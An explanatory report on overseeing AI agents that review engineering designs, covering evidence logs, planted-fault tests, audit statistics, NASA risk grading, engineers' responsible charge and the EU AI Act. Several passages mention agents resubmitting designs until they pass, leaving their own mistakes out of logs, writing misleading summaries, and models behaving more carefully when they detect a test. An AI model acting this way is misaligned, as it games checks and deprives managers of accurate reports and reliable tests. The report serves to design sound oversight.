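The more often the reviewer returns an inconclusive verdict, the more work the manager has. In Mahmud's chip data, sending the two best reviewers' disagreements to a person would add about 4% of cases to the queue. A reviewer that called half of all designs inconclusive would hand most of the work back to the manager. The system also must not accept an inconclusive design because nobody responded in time. CFD Forge used the inconclusive verdict correctly in its mesh study, but that is only one case.

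### An evidence log behind each verdict

A log should let another engineer reconstruct the verdict. It should record the version of the requirements, the simulation inputs, the language model and its instructions, the result of each check, any earlier rejections and the name of the approver. This guards against misleading summaries and against an agent resubmitting the same design until it passes. Ordinary code should write the log, since an agent might leave out its own mistakes.

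Even careful logging can leave gaps. Oza and colleagues recorded the model's name and output for each call in CFD Forge, but one repair call went unlogged, and a separate component that described pictures of the flow didn't record which model it used. From the provider's daily usage records, the researchers inferred that 15 of this component's 23 calls had gone to a different model from the one used elsewhere, because the program falls back on that model when nobody specifies one. The pictures had no influence on the verdicts. If a model approved designs from pictures, though, the same gap would leave the manager unsure which model had approved them.

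Storing the log costs little, but reading it takes time. Code can do some of the reading, for example by checking that each number in an agent's summary matches the log, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

### The manager's own judgement first

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This addresses anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, and so also addresses automation bias.

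For the bracket, the manager could start with a hand calculation. If the weight of the 40 kg unit acts 15 cm from the wall, it bends the bracket with a moment of about 59 newton-metres. For a flat steel arm 6 mm thick and 25 mm deep, the textbook formula gives

stress = 6M / (bh²) = 6 × 59 / (0.006 × 0.025²) ≈ 94 megapascals,

where M is the moment, b the thickness and h the depth. A simulated peak of 110 is plausible, because the formula ignores the extra stress at the inner corner. A result of 25 or 400 would need an explanation. The estimate would therefore catch an agent that had read pounds as newtons, but it wouldn't catch a missing 4% correction.

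When a manager cannot calculate a result by hand, such as the strain in a stent with 1,650 adjustable values, they can write down what would justify rejecting the design, then look for that evidence before reading the verdict.

This safeguard takes the manager time on every design, so it makes most sense for designs that could do the most harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They don't test the proposal, but a company that adopts it will collect the data needed to do so. The company can compare the manager's first opinions with the final decisions to see how often the agent changed the manager's mind, and later checks can show how often the change was a mistake.

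### Planted faults in the review queue

To test whether the manager would notice a bad design, someone else adds a design with a planted fault to the queue and records whether it passes. The approval rate can't show this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed fault as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

A few planted faults can expose rubber-stamping, because a manager who catches 80% of faults has less than a 1% chance of missing three in a row (0.2³ = 0.008). Showing that a manager is careful takes more planted faults, because the manager must catch 14 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the true catch rate is above 80%.

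The planted faults must resemble the ones agents make. In Mahmud's study, models caught artificial faults more easily than natural ones, so designs that caused trouble in the past are a good source. The same queue can test the reviewing agent, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An agent might therefore review a design with an obviously planted fault more carefully than an ordinary one.

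Each planted fault takes up a review. The system has to remove the faulty design afterwards, whatever the verdict, or a deliberately weak bracket could reach the workshop. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the records are also a form of workplace surveillance. If a company uses them to rank its engineers, the engineers may concentrate on spotting planted faults. The planted-fault experiments described earlier tested models and automated checks, not human managers.

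### Audits of accepted and rejected designs

In an audit, a second engineer thoroughly rechecks a random sample of designs after the verdict. Suppose 60 accepted designs contain no bad one. If the true share of bad designs among all accepted ones is p, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

The chance of a clean sample falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. A larger share would make a clean sample less likely, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound. The bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the sample size, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here that gives 3/60, or 5%.

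If an audit of 60 accepted designs finds no bad ones, the true share of bad designs could still be anywhere from zero to an upper bound of about 5%. Among 1,000 accepted designs, nearly 50 could be bad. If the audit finds one bad design, the bound rises to 7.7%.

For the calculation to hold, software must choose the sample at random, because a manager might pick the designs that are easiest to check. The company must fix the sample size in advance, so that nobody can stop while the results look good. The review process must also stay the same. At five audits a week, 60 audits take 12 weeks, and if the company switches to a new model halfway through, the sample will combine verdicts from two different reviewers.

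The most doubtful assumption is that the auditor recognises every bad design. If the auditor catches only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × d).

| Designs audited, none found bad | Upper bound, perfect auditor | Upper bound, auditor who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Planted faults can help estimate d, the auditor's catch rate, but a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty: an auditor who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true catch rate of only about 50%. The auditor should also use different evidence where possible, such as a finer mesh or a second program, because someone who reruns the same flawed simulation will probably agree with it.

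Managers need to audit rejected designs as well as accepted ones to see how many sound designs the review rejects. Suppose a reviewer accepts 200 designs and rejects 800, and audits suggest that 5% of the accepted designs are flawed and 10% of the rejected ones are sound. The reviewer then accepted 10 of the 730 flawed designs, a false acceptance rate of 1.4%, and rejected 80 of the 270 sound ones, a false rejection rate of 30%.

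The statistics are well established, but the audits take a lot of labour. Sixty audits at two hours each take 120 hours. Sixty runs of the fuller stent model, at 39 hours each, would take 2,340 hours of computing.

### Matching the effort to the consequence

Sixty full audits would be excessive for a coat hook but might be too few for a turbine disc. NASA's standard, which the agency wrote partly in response to the investigation of the *Columbia* space shuttle accident, helps projects decide how much checking a simulation needs. A project rates, from one to five, the harm that a wrong decision could do (consequence) and how heavily the decision relies on the simulation (influence).

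| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Red simulations are clear candidates for the full standard. The project's managers and a designated technical authority decide together whether to apply it to yellow ones. Green ones have no pressing need for it.

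A bracket that drops a 40 kg unit onto a pavement could kill someone, so the consequence is catastrophic. If the company relies only on the simulation, the simulation's influence is controlling and the rating is red. If the company also load-tests some brackets under realistic conditions, the influence may fall to minor and the rating to yellow. The early airfoil search relied entirely on simulation, but a mistake there would mostly have wasted time, so its rating would be green or yellow.

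ASME V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, uses the same two factors and calls for more rigorous evidence as the combined risk rises. NASA (2026) notes in its handbook for applying the standard that V&V 40 adapted several NASA concepts.

NASA also has projects grade the evidence itself from 0 to 4 on separate factors. For validation, a 2 means the key results match data from a sufficiently similar system, and a 4 means all results match the real system across its full operating range. NASA sets no pass mark, so each project chooses its own thresholds in advance and reports any shortfall. NASA also advises against combining the grades, since a high score for verification can't make up for missing validation.

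The 2026 handbook extends this approach to AI. It applies most directly to AI that predicts how a physical system will behave, such as a surrogate model. NASA considers the standard less applicable to chatbots and note-takers, but advises projects to assess how AI that analyses simulation output could affect credibility. That advice seems to cover a reviewing agent, even though the agent doesn't calculate stresses itself.

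A company could use the same grid for verdicts. It might let code and the reviewing agent decide green cases, with occasional audits, and have the manager review yellow ones. For red cases, it could require the manager to make their own estimate first and someone independent to redo the calculation. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme. Someone outside the project would need to check the ratings, because a team under time pressure has a reason to call its design green.

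### Who answers for an approved design

In the United States and Canada, licensed engineers certify certain documents with a seal. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors forbids licensees to seal work unless they were in responsible charge of it. An engineer who uses AI must also be able to reproduce the output independently, and shouldn't use AI for work outside their existing competence.

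The National Society of Professional Engineers states in *Responsible Charge* that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, doesn't meet the definition of responsible charge. A manager who only clicks "approve" on a finished bracket from an agent loop would probably fail this test. One who set the requirements, examined intermediate designs and sent some back has a much better case.

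NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to AI in its ruling *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer had used unfamiliar AI drafting software to prepare plans for groundwater infrastructure and had given them only a cursory review. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board ruled that using the software was acceptable but that failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing the plans was unethical.

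The same engineer had also used AI to draft a report, but had checked its facts against professional journals. The board accepted that the report remained under the engineer's direction and control, though it objected that the report lacked citations and that the engineer had uploaded the client's data without permission. The thoroughness of the review therefore mattered a great deal, even though much of it came after the software had written the draft.

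Other bodies agree that responsibility stays with the engineer. The American Society of Civil Engineers maintains in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI can't be held accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgement. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, also leaves responsibility with the engineer.

PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, gives more practical detail. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) tells engineers to test AI tools on problems with known answers, verify the output independently and keep auditable records. An engineer can't blame the software in a disciplinary case. PEGNL notes that it can discipline its members, but only the courts can decide who is legally liable for damage.

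PEGNL requires engineers to tell clients when AI materially influences the work, while NSPE's board found no general duty to do so unless the contract requires it.

These rules leave two gaps. Many engineers who design products for American manufacturers don't need a licence because state laws exempt them, so responsible charge matters more for a bridge than for a compressor blade. The profession is also still working out how its rules apply to agents. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, an online event in October 2026, described a working group that was still examining engineers' obligations when using agentic AI.

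### When Article 14 of the EU AI Act would apply

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. The article would cover a reviewing agent only if the agent counts as high-risk, and an ordinary design-review agent probably doesn't.

One of the two ways a system can become high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes safety components used in running critical infrastructure, so an agent that checks the drawings for a new water pump probably isn't covered, while one that approves changes to a working water network could be. Employment is also on the list, so an AI system that used planted faults to evaluate engineers might qualify even if the design-review agent didn't.

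The other way is through product safety law, if the AI is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. A reviewing agent used only in the design office isn't normally part of the product. The EU has also narrowed this category. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, features that merely assist users or optimise performance won't automatically count as high-risk, provided their failure doesn't create a safety risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own regulation.

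None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the current dates.

| Why the system is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Its use is listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| It falls under product safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was 2 August 2026 before the change. Companies whose agents fall outside both categories can still adopt the oversight measures voluntarily, and their engineers' professional duties apply either way.

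### A responsible person without enough time or information

An engineer named as responsible for reviews still needs time to do them. Suppose agents submit 40 designs a week and a proper review takes 30 minutes, for a total of 20 hours. Writing a ten-minute estimate before reviewing each of the ten riskiest designs adds nearly two hours, and four planted faults add another two. The manager spends about 24 hours a week on reviews, and an independent auditor who does five audits spends another ten.

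If the agents double their output, the reviews no longer fit into a working week. The company then has to add reviewers, send fewer designs to people or slow the agents down.

A one-line summary leaves the manager with too little information, and a complete log may be too long to read. NASA recommends that reports include dissenting technical opinions, and it requires reports to state the qualifications of the people who produced the results. For an agent loop, the report to the manager could also show the least certain result, the requirement with the smallest margin and any disagreement between reviewers.

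Some approvals need more than one person. Under North Carolina's competence rule, an aerodynamicist shouldn't take responsibility for a drone wing's structure. A structural engineer has to approve the structure and needs enough authority to reject it even if the aerodynamicist is satisfied.
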